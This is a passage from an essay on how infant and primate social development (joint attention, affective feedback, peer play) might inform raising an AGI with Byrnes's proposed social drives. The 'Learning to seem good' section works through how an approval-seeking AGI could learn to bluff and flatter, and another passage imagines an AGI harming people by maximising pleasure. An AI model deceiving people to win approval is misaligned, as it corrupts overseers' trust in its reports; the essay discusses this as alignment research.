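The monkeys in wire cages, who could see and hear others without touching them, don't settle the question either. Their neighbors could look and call back, so they lacked touch more than contingent responses. This makes them weaker evidence against learning from video than they first appear. The monkeys that recovered from a year of isolation after first watching others and then meeting younger ones fit Byrnes's proposal rather well, since they had both observation and interaction.

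Byrnes's own theory of the social drives suggests that watching people would fall short for Approval Reward. Sympathy Reward depends on how other people seem to feel, which a spectator can see, while Approval Reward depends on how they feel about the learner. A person in a video can look into the camera and smile, but the smile will be there whether the learner has just been generous or cruel, so the approval has zero contingency. The learner could find out from films what admired people approve of, and imagining their approval might be slightly rewarding, but it would never have won or lost anyone's approval by its own conduct. If this is right, a learner raised on video might become compassionate but almost indifferent to what anyone thought of it.

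The argument from other cultures has a different weakness. Lancy's evidence is about deliberate instruction, and a child can go without lessons while living among people who laugh at its jokes, take back what it grabs and answer when it calls. The evidence therefore supports leaving lessons out of the environment, but not leaving out contingently responsive agents.

The argument about time is the strongest of the three, although it depends on a speedup that Byrnes admits could be much lower or higher. At a speedup of 10, the 5,000 hours of company would add less than a third to the training time. Designers could also run copies of the AGI in parallel, as Byrnes suggests, let each one talk to a different person, and merge what they learned. Thirty copies could get through the 5,000 hours in a week. This would probably work better for learning facts about people than for learning to keep a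 friend, because each copy would know its partner for only a week. In the St Petersburg homes, training the staff seemed to help most where the same few caregivers stayed with each child.

An AGI has to slow down for people if they are to be responsive partners to it. If it kept running a thousand times faster than a person, a one-second pause before a reply would last nearly 17 minutes for it, and it might do many other things in that time.

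But contingent partners slow the learner down only if they are human. Artificial partners could respond at the learner's own speed, and designers could make them as contingent as they liked. The difficulty would be getting the responses right. Compton and Nagendran argue that training on human ratings pushes language models toward agreement, because raters prefer agreeable answers. A young AGI that grew up among such models would get an answer to everything it said, but might never meet a partner that objected to any of it.

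## Joint attention

The toddlers in the video-chat experiments had a teacher who responded to them, but to learn "meeping" they also had to know which action she meant. People usually work this out through joint attention, in which they attend to the same thing and each knows that the other is attending to it too.

### What makes attention joint

In *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans*, the developmental psychologist Michael Tomasello (2022) contrasts joint attention with two simpler behaviors that many primates share. In gaze following, one animal looks where another is looking. In parallel attention, which he calls co-orientation, several animals look at the same thing, perhaps because it made a loud noise.

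The distinction is harder to apply to software. Suppose two AI agents are investigating a server crash and both have the same log file open. Line 212 records a failed backup.

- Both agents stop at line 212, and neither knows that the other exists. Their attention is parallel. Two copies of one model might match almost perfectly without sharing anything.
- The first agent sees the second agent's cursor stop at line 212 and goes to find out what is there. This is the equivalent of gaze following.
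- Each agent can see the other's cursor but believes its own is hidden. Both now know that they are reading the same line. Yet if the first agent writes "that explains it", it has no reason to expect the second to know what "that" is.
- A shared display shows both cursors to both agents, and both know this. "That explains it" now works, and neither agent can later pretend it never saw the line.

Only the last case is joint attention. Let *p* stand for "both agents are reading line 212", and K₁ and K₂ for what the first and second agents know. In the third case, K₁*p* and K₂*p* are true. Joint attention also requires K₁K₂*p*, K₂K₁*p*, K₁K₂K₁*p* and so on without end. Eye contact can make all of these obvious at once, and no baby works through them one by one. In a thesis on the subject, Siposova distinguishes more finely between monitoring, common, mutual and shared attention.

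Researchers often count it as joint attention when a baby looks back and forth between an object and an adult's face. Tomasello considers this weak evidence, because the baby may just be checking that the adult is still there. The evidence is more convincing if sharing attention changes what the baby does afterwards. In experiments he reviews, one-year-olds were better at keeping track of what an adult had experienced when they had shared the experience with her than when one had only watched the other play.

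Thiele, Kalinke and colleagues (2023), in *Direct and Observed Joint Attention Modulate 9-Month-Old Infants’ Object Encoding*, report that babies encode an object differently both when they share attention to it with someone and when they watch two other people do so. This is mildly encouraging for Byrnes's idea of raising an AGI on video, though remembering an object is very different from caring about a person.

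### From shared attention to norms

Tomasello thinks shared attention underlies language, cooperation and norms. Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2023), in *The SocialAI School*, give a fuller summary of his theory, and together the two works yield this argument:

1. By about six months babies look where other people look, as apes do.
2. At around nine months they begin to form a "we" with a partner. The two have a joint goal and separate roles, and each is aware of the other's attention.
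3. Shared attention gives pointing its meaning. If we are looking for a ball and I point to a cupboard, you infer that I want you to look for the ball in there. On another day the same gesture could mean that the door needs fixing.
4. Words work in the same way, with the addition of conventions about which word refers to what.
5. People who attend to one thing together find that they see it differently. Children thereby acquire the idea of a perspective, and later the idea of a belief that may not match the facts.
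6. Partners who both know that they share a goal owe each other something. They protest if the other gives up, and they excuse themselves before leaving.
7. At around three, children extend the "we" to a whole group and enforce its rules ("It does not go like this!").

Most of the evidence comes from giving apes and children similar problems. When two chimpanzees worked together and one got her reward early, she almost always took it and left. Children in that position kept going until their partner got a reward too. In another experiment, both partners had to choose the same box from several. Chimpanzees eventually settled on one box, but took just as long to settle again with a new partner. Children agreed quickly, and faster with each new partner.

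These experiments show that several abilities occur together in children and are weak or missing in apes, but not that the first ability produces the rest. Chimpanzees also differ from children in other ways, such as hardly communicating while they cooperate, which might be enough to explain their trouble with the boxes. Tomasello also sets a high standard for commitment. When bonobos returned to grooming the same partner after an interruption, other researchers saw a possible commitment, while he saw a preference for company. His reading is reasonable, but he admits that animals without language will find it difficult to show obligation in the ways he asks for.

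The second step may also be less sudden than the theory implies. According to *The developmental origins of joint attention* (2025), babies' attempts to start joint attention emerge gradually, in some cases before nine months.

The most useful observation for a designer may be that three young chimpanzees raised by people never held up an object just to show it to somebody. They had attentive partners, so they probably lacked the wish to share. An artificial learner would need that wish as well as a partner, and the wish belongs among its drives rather than in its surroundings.

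### Blind children and deaf signers

Children born blind cannot follow anyone's gaze, yet they can learn to talk and make friends, so neither requires shared gaze. Both might still require joint attention, with touch and sound substituting for gaze. For example, a blind child and her father can both have their hands on a toy drum, and each can feel and hear what the other is doing with it.

Sighted babies use touch in a similar way. *Great ape infants' face touching and its role in social engagement* (Felicio and Bard, 2025) recorded 222 face touches by human and chimpanzee one-year-olds in 36 hours of observation. Almost all occurred while the infant and a partner were engaged with the same object or event.

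Many deaf children of hearing parents get little usable language in their early years. *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning* describes delays of several years in these children's understanding of false beliefs. The delays appear even on tests that involve hardly any words, so trouble following the instructions does not fully explain them.

Deaf children who came together at a school in Managua, Nicaragua, in the late 1970s and early 1980s had no sign language to learn, so they began to create one. Pyers and Senghas (2009), in *Language Promotes False-Belief Understanding*, tested adolescent and adult signers over two years. In the test, as Scientific American describes it, pictures show a boy putting a toy under a bed and leaving, and another boy then moving it. The signer chooses a final picture that shows the first boy looking either under the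 bed or in the new place. Signers who knew only the early, rudimentary form of the language tended to choose wrongly. Those whose language improved during the study also improved at the task.

People with more language usually also have more company, and the company could have caused the improvement. Studies of homesigners make that less likely. Homesigners are deaf adults who have never joined a signing community and communicate with hearing people through their own gestures. *False belief understanding requires language experience, but its precursor abilities do not* (Gagne, Goico and colleagues, 2018) reports that homesigners with more than 25 years of life among other people could work out what somebody else sees, but had limited understanding of false beliefs. The evidence on deafness is not entirely consistent, though. *Deafness, Hearing Loss and the Development of Mental State Reasoning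 Skills* includes a study of deaf young adults in which neither sign language ability nor the age at which they learned to sign predicted performance.

Homesigners, deaf people who have not learned a conventional language, can see where people look and can point things out to them, so their deafness is a poor test of joint attention, although researchers sometimes treat it as one. Their results suggest that joint attention is not sufficient for understanding false beliefs, but provide little evidence about whether it is necessary. Fellowship also appears not to depend on this understanding, since the first Nicaraguan signers formed a community and invented a language together even though many of them apparently could not predict where a boy with a false belief would look for his toy.

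### Other cultures and other apes

Bard, Keller and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention in Human and Chimpanzee Infants in Varied Socio‐Ecological Contexts*, argue that the usual picture of joint attention, in which a baby and its mother smile at each other over a toy, relies too much on the families psychologists have usually studied. Such scenes are common in middle-class Western homes, but elsewhere a baby may spend the day on somebody's back, own no toys, or live among adults who value calm over excitement. The paper's definition allows for touch as well as looking, for any partner, and for any mood.

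*Early communicative gestures in human and chimpanzee 1-year-olds* reports observations of eight British babies, twelve from Nso farming communities in Cameroon, ten from Aka foraging communities, and several groups of young chimpanzees. Both the human and the chimpanzee infants were engaged with a partner and a third thing about 65 percent of the time. So toys, smiles and a mother's gaze are only one version of joint attention, and a designer need not reproduce them.

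The result does not refute Tomasello, because two individuals can be engaged with the same object without each knowing that the other knows this. A European project, CORDIS's *The evolutionary and developmental origins of Joint Attention*, applied a stricter definition to 37 wild chimpanzee and 17 wild macaque mother-infant pairs and still found some joint attention. Human pairs had significantly more of it when they saw the same thing. The species may differ more in how often they share attention than in whether they can.

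### Why autism cannot settle the direction of cause

Autistic children tend to share attention less than other children do, and many have difficulties with social life. Sharing attention less could cause these difficulties, because the child would get less practice with people.

But a child who is less interested in company would also start fewer episodes of shared attention. Uppsala University's *Infants later diagnosed with autism follow adults’ gaze* favors this explanation, because the infants followed gaze but seldom tried to share attention themselves. An early difference in the brain could also produce both. Measuring joint attention years before the diagnosis doesn't rule out either alternative, since either difference may already be present by then.

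The same problem affects research on other children. *Testing the stability of theory of mind* cites strong links between joint attention in infancy and later understanding of other minds, but babies who are already sociable might do better at both. To find out whether joint attention affects social motivation, researchers would have to increase joint attention in a randomly chosen group of children and see whether their social motivation changed.

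### Joint attention in artificial agents

With artificial agents, researchers can change attention directly. Lee, Jaques and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Attention for Multi-Agent Coordination and Social Learning*, built agents whose networks spread a limited amount of attention over the squares of a grid, and rewarded them for attending to the same squares:

> reward = task reward − β × mismatch between the agents' attention maps

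The mismatch is zero when the maps are identical. The weight β starts at zero and rises during training.

In one game, an agent could collect berries worth one point, or two agents could catch a stag together for five points each. Agents given a bonus for joint attention learned to hunt the stag, while agents without it collected only berries. The bonus did not help in a coin-collecting game, apparently because taking the nearest coin worked well enough. It did help novices alongside an expert learn a six-step task faster, even though the task required no cooperation.

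Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their mechanism is not the same as human joint attention. The agents never see each other's attention maps, which only the training program compares. The bonus therefore produces parallel attention, which was evidently enough to help agents that trained together.

*Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) tested the same joint-attention bonus in a game where two agents must pick the same card out of five without communicating. The agents always succeeded with their training partner but did no better than chance with a partner from another training run. Like the chimpanzees with their boxes, they had learned a habit that an unfamiliar partner didn't share.

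Benintendi and colleagues then made three changes. They shuffled the cards' colors and positions separately for each agent, so that a rule like "always pick red" would fail. They let each agent see where its partner had just been attending. They trained each agent to attend to whichever card its partner would attend to next. The new agents matched 87 percent of the time with training partners and 82 percent with strangers. Removing any one of the three changes brought success with strangers back to chance, so all three were necessary within that design. In a cooking game, where the agents often could not see the same things, the gain was smaller.

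Each of these agents reacts to a partner that is reacting to it, which is closer to joint attention than anything in the stag hunt. But an agent could play well without representing that its partner knows it is being watched, as in the third log-file case.

Kovač and colleagues tried to test that further step in simple grid worlds, where an agent has to find a hidden apple with help from a scripted character. The character names a random object's color before the two make eye contact and the right object's color afterwards. The agent never learned to tell the two kinds of hint apart well enough to solve the task. Success would have proved little, however, because the agent could have simply ignored anything said before eye contact, and the scripted character had no attention to share.

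The same agents were poor at applying what they had learned to new situations. They followed a pointing gesture 95.2 percent of the time with familiar objects, but when the character pointed at one of two doors, they chose correctly 45.2 percent of the time, no better than guessing. These were small agents that learned from scratch, so their failures are weak evidence about today's models. *Eyes on VLM* (Wang, 2026) finds that models trained on images and text are still far behind specialized systems at locating exactly what a person is looking at, but much closer at recognizing that people in a picture are sharing attention, though this is a different skill from taking part in joint attention.

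### Communicating and caring

The agents in these games coordinated because it raised their own reward, not because they cared about their partners, so the experiments can only show how joint attention affects coordination.

Two experiments that Tomasello ran with a colleague bear more directly on social motivation. In the first, chimpanzees and bonobos stayed nearer to a partner after watching a video together than after watching different ones. In the second, a human partner looked at the child or chimpanzee either just as the video began or at a later, irrelevant moment. Children stayed nearer to a partner who had looked at the start, when the look signalled that they were both watching. The timing made no difference to chimpanzees. Parallel attention seems to be enough to draw apes closer, and knowing that it is shared adds something for children. But staying near somebody for a few minutes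 is an undemanding test of social motivation.

*Emotional engagements predict and enhance social cognition in young chimpanzees* reports that chimpanzees between 5 and 12 months old were better at joint attention if they received more responsive care. Their past engagement with caregivers and their mood at the time predicted both joint attention and cooperation. Once the researchers accounted for engagement and mood, joint attention and cooperation were no longer associated. If human development is similar, enjoyable engagement with others may produce both, in which case extra practice at joint attention would not make a learner more cooperative.

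The European project was designed to test whether joint attention predicts later cooperation in children, but its 2022 report came before the final data were in. The report did show that 18-month-olds in Uganda were more likely to help than those in Britain, even though British mothers gave more explicit encouragement.

Byrnes's two drives do not obviously require joint attention either. A person who doesn't know anyone is watching can trigger Sympathy Reward, and eye contact can trigger Approval Reward without an object that both people attend to. Joint attention becomes useful when the learner has to work out what somebody's feelings are about. A father who frowns may be upset about the cup his daughter has just broken or about a message on his phone. She may only need to follow his gaze to tell which, and that doesn't require joint attention.

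Obligations between partners depend on what both know they have agreed. A learner that never developed joint attention might be sympathetic and still not understand what it owed to a partner. Halfway through helping one person, it might leave to help somebody in greater need and not see why it should tell the first person before leaving.

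## Affective feedback

The girl who broke the cup can learn several things from her father's face. If he picks up a shard and winces, she sees that he is in pain. If he frowns at her, she learns what he thinks of what she did. If she bursts into tears and he pulls an exaggerated sad face before comforting her, she sees her own emotion on somebody else. The term "affective feedback" covers all of this, but the expressions do three different jobs:

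- **Display** shows what another individual feels, whatever the cause.
- **Approval** (or disapproval) shows how another individual feels about the learner or its conduct.
- **Mirroring** reflects the learner's own emotion back to it.

People can display an emotion without feeling it or judging the person who sees it. The characters in a film display plenty of emotion, but none of it is approval of the viewer, and a parent who mirrors a baby's anger is not angry.

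### What the two drives need

Sympathy Reward depends on how pleased or displeased another person seems, and displays of emotion supply that information. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes argues that social instincts can respond directly only to other people's feelings, not to what they see or think. The Steering Subsystem has its own signals for pain, goosebumps and a racing heart, so it can use the information that a friend seems to be in pain. It can't use the information that a friend is looking at a saxophone.

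The brain also has to distinguish another person's feelings from its own reaction to that person. Byrnes proposes a separate predictor for each. If your boss is a bully, one predictor uses what you see and learns that the boss's approach usually means stress for you. The other uses your concepts of feelings, which it learned to interpret when you were stressed yourself, and responds when the boss seems stressed. Sympathy Reward relies on the second predictor. The learner therefore needs feelings of its own. It also needs to see other people's expressions together with their causes, so that its concept of pain comes to include another person's wince as well as its own sore finger.

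Approval Reward uses the same reading of feelings when the other person is thinking about the learner, so it needs no new kind of signal. The signal must arrive at the right time and, to teach the learner anything about how to behave, must depend on what the learner did.

Byrnes gives mirroring no role, but it could still help the learner tell its own feelings apart, an ability both drives require.

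### Social biofeedback

In biofeedback training, adults learn to notice and control a bodily state, such as muscle tension, by watching a meter that tracks it. Gergely and Watson (1996), in *The social biofeedback theory of parental affect-mirroring*, propose that parents do the meter's job for babies. The process would go roughly like this:

1. A baby has an emotion and shows it, but cannot yet recognize it from the inside as a particular emotion.
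2. The parent responds with a "marked" version of the expression, exaggerated enough that the baby doesn't take it for the parent's own feeling.
3. The baby notices that these displays depend on something it is doing, and tries to produce more of them. Gergely and Watson call this contingency detection and maximizing.
4. In the process, the baby becomes sensitive to the internal state that goes with the display.

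Gergely and Watson's theory differs from Byrnes's on whether babies can learn to tell their feelings apart without a parent mirroring them. In Byrnes's account, the cortex builds concepts of feelings by learning to predict signals from the body, much as it builds visual concepts by learning to predict signals from the eyes. A parent might speed this up but would not be essential. Gergely and Watson's theory suggests that a baby without mirroring would have a much vaguer sense of its own emotions, and so presumably of other people's.

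The question matters less for an artificial learner, because its designers can label its internal variables or give it direct access to them. Mirroring by people would be harder to arrange, because people won't respond with a sad face to distress that appears only in a log file.

### The still face

In 1978 Edward Tronick and colleagues introduced a procedure in which an adult plays face to face with a baby as usual, then looks at the baby with a blank face and doesn't respond for a few minutes, and then resumes normal play.

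In a 2009 review and set of meta-analyses drawing on more than 80 studies, Judi Mesman and colleagues found that babies smile less, look at the adult less and become more upset during the still face. Some of this carries over into the final stage, when babies are still less cheerful and more upset than at the start.

Babies react reliably to the still-face procedure, but they are reacting to the last few minutes. Their reaction shows that they notice when an adult's face goes blank. It doesn't show that they need expressive faces to become sympathetic. The procedure is also used more to measure babies than to change how they develop, and *Autonomic nervous system functioning assessed during the Still-Face Paradigm* (Jones-Mason, Alkon and colleagues, 2018) describes it as one of the most widely used measures of how babies react. Nor can it identify which function of affective feedback the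 babies miss, because a blank, unresponsive adult shows no emotion, gives no approval and mirrors nothing. To separate affect from contingency, an adult would have to keep answering the baby promptly, but in a flat voice and with a blank face.

Babies of depressed mothers may live with a milder version of the still face for months. *Effects of Maternal Depression in the Still-Face Paradigm*, another meta-analysis, raises the possibility that these babies use positive expressions to regulate their own distress. If so, a smile does not always mean that the baby is happy, which would also make it harder to train a machine to read feelings from faces.

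### Sending and reading signals

In a 1967 experiment by Robert Miller, William Caul and Arthur Mirsky, isolated monkeys could not use a partner's face to avoid a shock. The experiment paired them with wild-born monkeys and tested them as both senders and readers of expressions, so it could show that they failed both to read a normal monkey's expressions and to send usable ones.

The failure to send is surprising if facial expressions are innate. Leonard's thesis on stumptail macaques, a related species, found that infants isolated until three months of age could still produce all the communication signals examined. Miller's monkeys spent four times as long alone and belonged to a different species, so the results need not conflict. A monkey might also be able to make every expression but still not make the right one when a partner could use it.

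The isolates' failure to read faces fits the idea that emotional display is necessary, because they had never seen a frightened face followed by something frightening. But they had also missed approval, mirroring and everything else that company provides. And a monkey could do well on the test without caring about the other monkey, because it only had to read the other's face to avoid a shock.

### Praise and callous behavior

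Luke Hyde and colleagues measured callousness in 561 adopted children, half of whom had joined their adoptive families within two days of birth. The biological mothers therefore contributed genes and a pregnancy but very little upbringing.

The researchers asked the biological mothers about serious antisocial behavior. When the children were 18 months old, observers watched the adoptive mothers and children during a three-minute cleanup task and counted remarks such as "good job". They did this for only the first 334 families. At 27 months, the adoptive mothers reported on the children's callous behavior.

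Children whose biological mothers had been more antisocial were somewhat more callous (the standardized effect was 0.16, where 1 would mean that the two rose in lockstep). Children whose adoptive mothers praised them more were less callous (−0.19), even after the researchers accounted for how callous the children already were at 18 months. The two effects also interacted:

| Adoptive mother's praise | Effect of biological mother's antisocial behavior |
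|---|---|
| low | 0.24 |
| high | 0.01 |

The inherited risk nearly disappeared when children received plenty of praise. *Conduct disorders and psychopathy in children and adolescents* describes a companion study of the same families, which found that part of the inherited risk operated through fearlessness. Very positive parenting by adoptive mothers weakened that link too.

These results give good reason to think that upbringing matters more for some learners than for others. But the families were not part of a randomized trial, and the adoptive mothers who gave the praise also rated the children. A generous mother might rate almost any child low on callousness, which would hide an inherited difference rather than prevent it. The children were also only two years old, and Byrnes would expect much of the benefit to fade, given his reading of the twin and adoption research.

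It is also unclear whether the praise mattered as warmth or as a reward. *Warmth and reciprocity with mothers, and young children's resilience* distinguishes warmth, which may help a child form attachments and recognize distress, from rewarding a child for being kind. The mothers in the adoption study mostly praised their children for tidying up. That is unlikely to have taught the children guilt, so the praise was probably a sign of a generally warm relationship.

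Research on identical twins also suggests that warmth matters. *Annual Research Review* (2025), an overview of early conduct problems, reports that the twin who received less warmth tended to be more callous but not more aggressive, whereas the twin who received harsher treatment tended to be both. Genetic differences are unlikely to explain this, since identical twins have the same genes, but a child's callousness may also make a parent less warm. In the Bucharest trial, by contrast, the benefit for boys seemed to come from how caregivers responded to distress, not from general warmth. *Warmth and reciprocity* cites a study that followed children from infancy and measured warmth and response to distress separately, and each predicted less callousness. A designer therefore has no good reason to provide a partner who responds promptly but coldly, or one who is warm but ignores distress.

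### Moebius syndrome and blindness

People with Moebius syndrome are born with facial paralysis and cannot smile or frown. They can see other people's expressions but can't copy them, and as babies they gave their parents no facial expressions to mirror. By contrast, parents of blind children can see what their children feel and respond to it, but the children can't see their parents' faces.

The table compares these conditions with the experiments:

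| Situation | Display | Approval | Mirroring |
|---|---|---|---|
| still-faced adult | none | none | none |
| recording of the mother | normal | unrelated to the baby's acts | only by coincidence |
| total isolation | none | none | none |
| Moebius syndrome | normal | normal | of voice and gesture, not face |
| blindness | by voice and touch | by voice and touch | by voice and touch |

Some theories hold that we recognize an expression by subtly copying it and noticing how that feels. San Francisco State University's *Expressionless faces provide clues on how we read emotions* (2010) describes a test of this idea by Kathleen Bogart and David Matsumoto, who compared 37 adults with Moebius syndrome, which causes facial paralysis, to 37 matched controls. The two groups were equally good at identifying emotions in photographs. Among the people with Moebius syndrome, those who reported being able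 to make some expressions did no better than the rest.

People can therefore recognize expressions in photographs without copying them, and apparently without having had their own faces mirrored in infancy. *Efficient recognition of facial expressions does not require motor simulation* reaches a similar conclusion about copying, and argues that when an observer's face muscles or motor areas respond to an expression, the response may come after recognition, perhaps as a way to show empathy.

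The results don't prove that other people recognize faces without copying them. Bend Bulletin's *Seeking emotional clues, absent facial expressions* (2010) reports the suggestion that people with facial paralysis learn to rely on other brain systems. The published review exchange on *Efficient recognition* explains how that could happen. Adults constantly imitate babies, so most babies could learn which of their own movements go with which expressions and later use that link to interpret faces. A baby with facial paralysis never experiences the link and might learn to recognize faces by sight alone, as birdwatchers learn to recognize thousands of species without imitating them. Mirroring and visual learning would then each be sufficient for the same skill, like B and C in the earlier example.

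The evidence on Moebius syndrome is also less consistent than the adult study suggests. *Congenital facial palsy and emotion processing* describes the results on emotion recognition as mixed. *Children with facial paralysis due to Moebius syndrome exhibit reduced autonomic modulation* (2019) studied 13 children aged about nine and found that their bodies responded less to other people's expressions. In Byrnes's theory, the strength of Sympathy Reward depends on bodily arousal as well as on what the other person seems to feel. A child might therefore recognize a sad face but be less moved by it. However, nobody has shown that these children care less about others, and the sample was small.

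Blind children make friends, and nobody regards them as callous, so seeing faces is not necessary for social motivation. They still hear people laugh, sigh and cry, and they feel how people hold them. Byrnes's innate detectors respond to voices and touch as well as faces, so his theory predicts that blind children should have both drives. Their development shows that sound and touch can replace sight, but it does not show that social motivation could develop without any sign of other people's feelings.

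### Making emotions legible to a machine

The brain's reward circuitry can find a learned concept such as "she is upset" only because its predictors connect the concept to signals the circuitry already has. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes considers how programmers could arrange something similar, and lists three ingredients:

1. The AGI has concepts of human emotions, and the code outside its learned model can tell which concept is which.
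2. The AGI uses those concepts when it notices or thinks about people.
3. Those thoughts trigger something like Sympathy Reward and Approval Reward.

Byrnes sees three ways to get the first ingredient. Programmers could copy biology by giving the AGI human-like emotions and letting its predictors learn from them. They could use interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. The AGI would watch a lot of video and form concepts of emotion because they help it predict what people do, and the programmers would then find and label those concepts. Or they could build the concepts by hand. He thinks this last option barely makes sense, because the AGI would still have to learn how each emotion relates to sights, sounds and situations, which is harder than listing the emotions.

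Byrnes leans toward interpretability, although all three methods would work better with a detailed model of human emotions, which nobody has. For the other two ingredients, he sees no plausible alternative to copying biology. Software that detects faces and speech would direct the AGI's attention to people, and paying attention to them might be slightly rewarding. Video could then provide Sympathy Reward. Approval Reward would need live conversation, in which someone asks for help with a problem, the AGI solves it, and the person says "great!"

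So Byrnes's plan includes display and approval. If the programmers label the AGI's emotion concepts themselves, it can do without mirroring.

### Learning to seem good

Byrnes thinks an AGI with only Sympathy Reward would be dangerous, which is a reason not to leave out approval too, even though conversation is much slower than video. Such an AGI would want people to feel as much pleasure as possible, and if it were powerful enough, it might put everyone on a heroin drip. He believes Approval Reward works against this in people by making us care about norms, other people's preferences and what sort of person we are.

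Making approval rewarding also carries a risk. Suppose the AGI admires a man named Hugh. His approval will sometimes follow honesty and sometimes flattery, but it will always follow something that made a good impression on him. Byrnes expects the AGI to learn to seem honest before it learns to be honest, because it will learn whatever predicts Hugh's immediate reaction, which depends on appearances.

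Some made-up numbers show how strong the pull could be. When the AGI admits that it doesn't know something, Hugh approves 60 percent of the time. When it bluffs, half its guesses are wrong, and Hugh catches a fraction *d* of the wrong ones. He never approves of a bluff he catches, and he approves of 95 percent of the others:

> approval for bluffing = 0.95 × (1 − 0.5 × *d*)

If Hugh catches a fifth of the wrong guesses, bluffing wins his approval about 86 percent of the time. He would have to catch nearly three quarters of them before honesty won more approval than bluffing.

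One remedy would be to stop updating the AGI's reactions after it has learned to win approval honestly and before it discovers the shortcuts. Byrnes doubts that honesty would come first. He prefers to start from a desire that has nothing to do with approval. A girl who loves birds, for example, will tend to admire people who know a lot about them, and through Approval Reward she will become proud of knowing about birds herself. Similarly, an AGI with an innate dislike of confusion might come to admire people who explain things clearly and truthfully, and take pride in doing the same. Byrnes would still include approval from real people, partly because the AGI should share what it learns with them. He admits that the scheme looks convoluted and that he doesn't fully understand how the pride would form.

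Byrnes is also unsure whether approval has to continue after development. People tend to behave badly when they are isolated or have unchecked power, which suggests that approval maintains good conduct as well as producing it. But Byrnes notices that he worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them. He takes this as a sign that pride in honesty can grow stronger than the fear of disapproval. He tentatively thinks such pride could survive in an AGI far more powerful than the people around it, but only if its designers set things up correctly.

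### Labels in place of faces

Of the three jobs, display is the most likely to be necessary for sympathy, because a learner that gets no information about other people's feelings cannot respond to them. But the information doesn't have to come from a face. Sympathy Reward needs an estimate of how somebody feels, and an accurate label on a video could help provide one. Labels could also let designers build an AGI that lacks spite but recognizes it in others just as well, because the AGI would not have to learn about the emotion from its own experience.

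The label would have to train the learner's own concepts rather than substitute for them. If an AGI felt sympathy only when the word "pain" appeared in its input, it would feel nothing for a friend in another city whose pain nobody had labeled. Artificial agents can learn to interpret a partner's expression for themselves, so a designer could use labels early and then let the agent rely on its own understanding.

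Deciding when to stop training on the labels is a harder problem. A labeler who judges by facial expressions will mark a polite smile as happiness. If the AGI works out that the smiling person is miserable, further training on the labels will teach it to ignore what it has understood. But stopping early would leave in place any mistakes the AGI has already learned. Byrnes calls a general version of this problem the "visceral reaction updating dilemma" and mostly leans toward letting the updates continue, as they do in people.

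Labeling approval is less useful, because an AGI would have little trouble detecting it. When Hugh says "great!", he has already supplied the label. But he can't make his approval depend on whether the AGI was honest unless he has some way to find out.

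## Peers of similar capability

The AGI can learn what an admired person likes through Hugh's approval, but it gets no practice settling disputes with somebody equally strong who wants the same thing. A father who wants a toy back can take it or, if he is tired of arguing, buy a second one. Two four-year-olds who want the same toy can't do either. Each can spoil the game for the other, and neither will always give way out of kindness, so they have to find an arrangement both will tolerate.

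How equal they need to be depends on what a fight costs. Suppose the toy is worth 1 to each child, taking turns gives each of them half of that, and a fight costs each child *c*, win or lose. If one child would win with probability *q*, both prefer taking turns as long as

> ½ − *c* < *q* < ½ + *c*

If fighting over a toy sets a child back by a fifth of the toy's value, a child who would win 60 percent of fights is still better off taking turns, but one who would win 90 percent is better off fighting. This comparison leaves out the weaker child's option of going home, which ends the game for both and can make up for a lack of strength. It also explains only why children would share, and a child who takes turns because fighting would leave them worse off may not care about fairness.

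### Piaget's marble players

The psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children learn to care about fairness mainly from each other. For *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he asked Swiss boys to teach him to play marbles. The younger boys regarded the rules as sacred but constantly broke them. By the age of ten or eleven, boys treated a rule as an agreement the players could change if everyone consented.

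Piaget attributed the difference to who has the power. A child respects an adult without expecting the same respect in return, so an adult's rule seems to come from outside and needs no reason. Another child can ask why, refuse, or make a counter-offer. To agree, both have to consider how the rule looks to the other.

But ten-year-olds differ from six-year-olds in many ways besides how much they have argued with other children. In a more direct test, published in 1992, Ann Kruger had girls of about eight discuss moral dilemmas with either their mother or another girl. Those who had talked with another girl reasoned better afterwards than those who had talked with their mother. This supports Piaget, although the study tested moral reasoning rather than behaviour such as sharing.

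Other research suggests that children need less from their peers than Piaget thought. Judith Smetana found in 1981 that preschoolers distinguish hitting from breaking a school rule, and consider hitting wrong even where no rule forbids it. In 2011 Marco Schmidt and Jessica Sommerville reported that 15-month-olds look longer at an unequal division of food than at an equal one, which suggests that they expect equal division before they have had much practice negotiating with anyone. Peers may still teach children to be fair when it means giving something up, which looking times can't measure.

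### Harris's group socialization theory

The psychologist Judith Rich Harris argued in *Where Is the Child's Environment?* (1995) that peers shape a child's personality much more than parents, who have no important long-term effect on it. In her account, children learn separately how to behave in each setting, and they don't apply what they learn at home elsewhere. Outside the home, they adopt the behavior of the group they identify with. An example is a child of immigrants who speaks with her classmates' accent instead of her parents'.

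Piaget's theory suggests that a single well-matched playmate could help an artificial learner a lot. But Harris thought that groups pass on culture and shape personality, and that relationships between two people don't. On her theory, the learner would need a group it counted itself part of.

The developmental psychologist Deborah Vandell objected in 2000 that parents, siblings, teachers and friends all influence children. Harris replied in *Socialization, Personality Development, and the Child's Environments* that each does so only in its own domain, and that the data could not rule out that parents have no long-term effect, which is a weaker claim than showing that they have none. Twin and adoption studies can't show that parents are dispensable either, because nearly all the children they compare had parents. Children also choose friends who resemble them, so members of a group may have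 been alike before they met.

In an interview, *Children Don't Do Things Half Way*, Harris called her theory of personality development largely untested. She later told Scientific American that group socialization theory was incomplete. It explained how children are socialized much better than why their personalities differ.

She also described how, when children split into groups, the differences between the groups grow. Children who pride themselves on being bad get worse, and the groups often become hostile to each other. This should worry anyone planning to raise a population of artificial agents together, as Softmax intends, because the obvious group for the agents to define themselves against would be people.

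### Monkeys with only mothers or only peers

*Social Deprivation in Monkeys* (Harlow and Harlow, Scientific American, 1962) suggested that peers might matter even more than mothers to a rhesus monkey's emotional development. Researchers can test this by raising some infants with mothers but no peers, and others with peers but no mothers. If each group lacked a different ability, the result would be a double dissociation, which is good evidence that mothers and peers play different roles.

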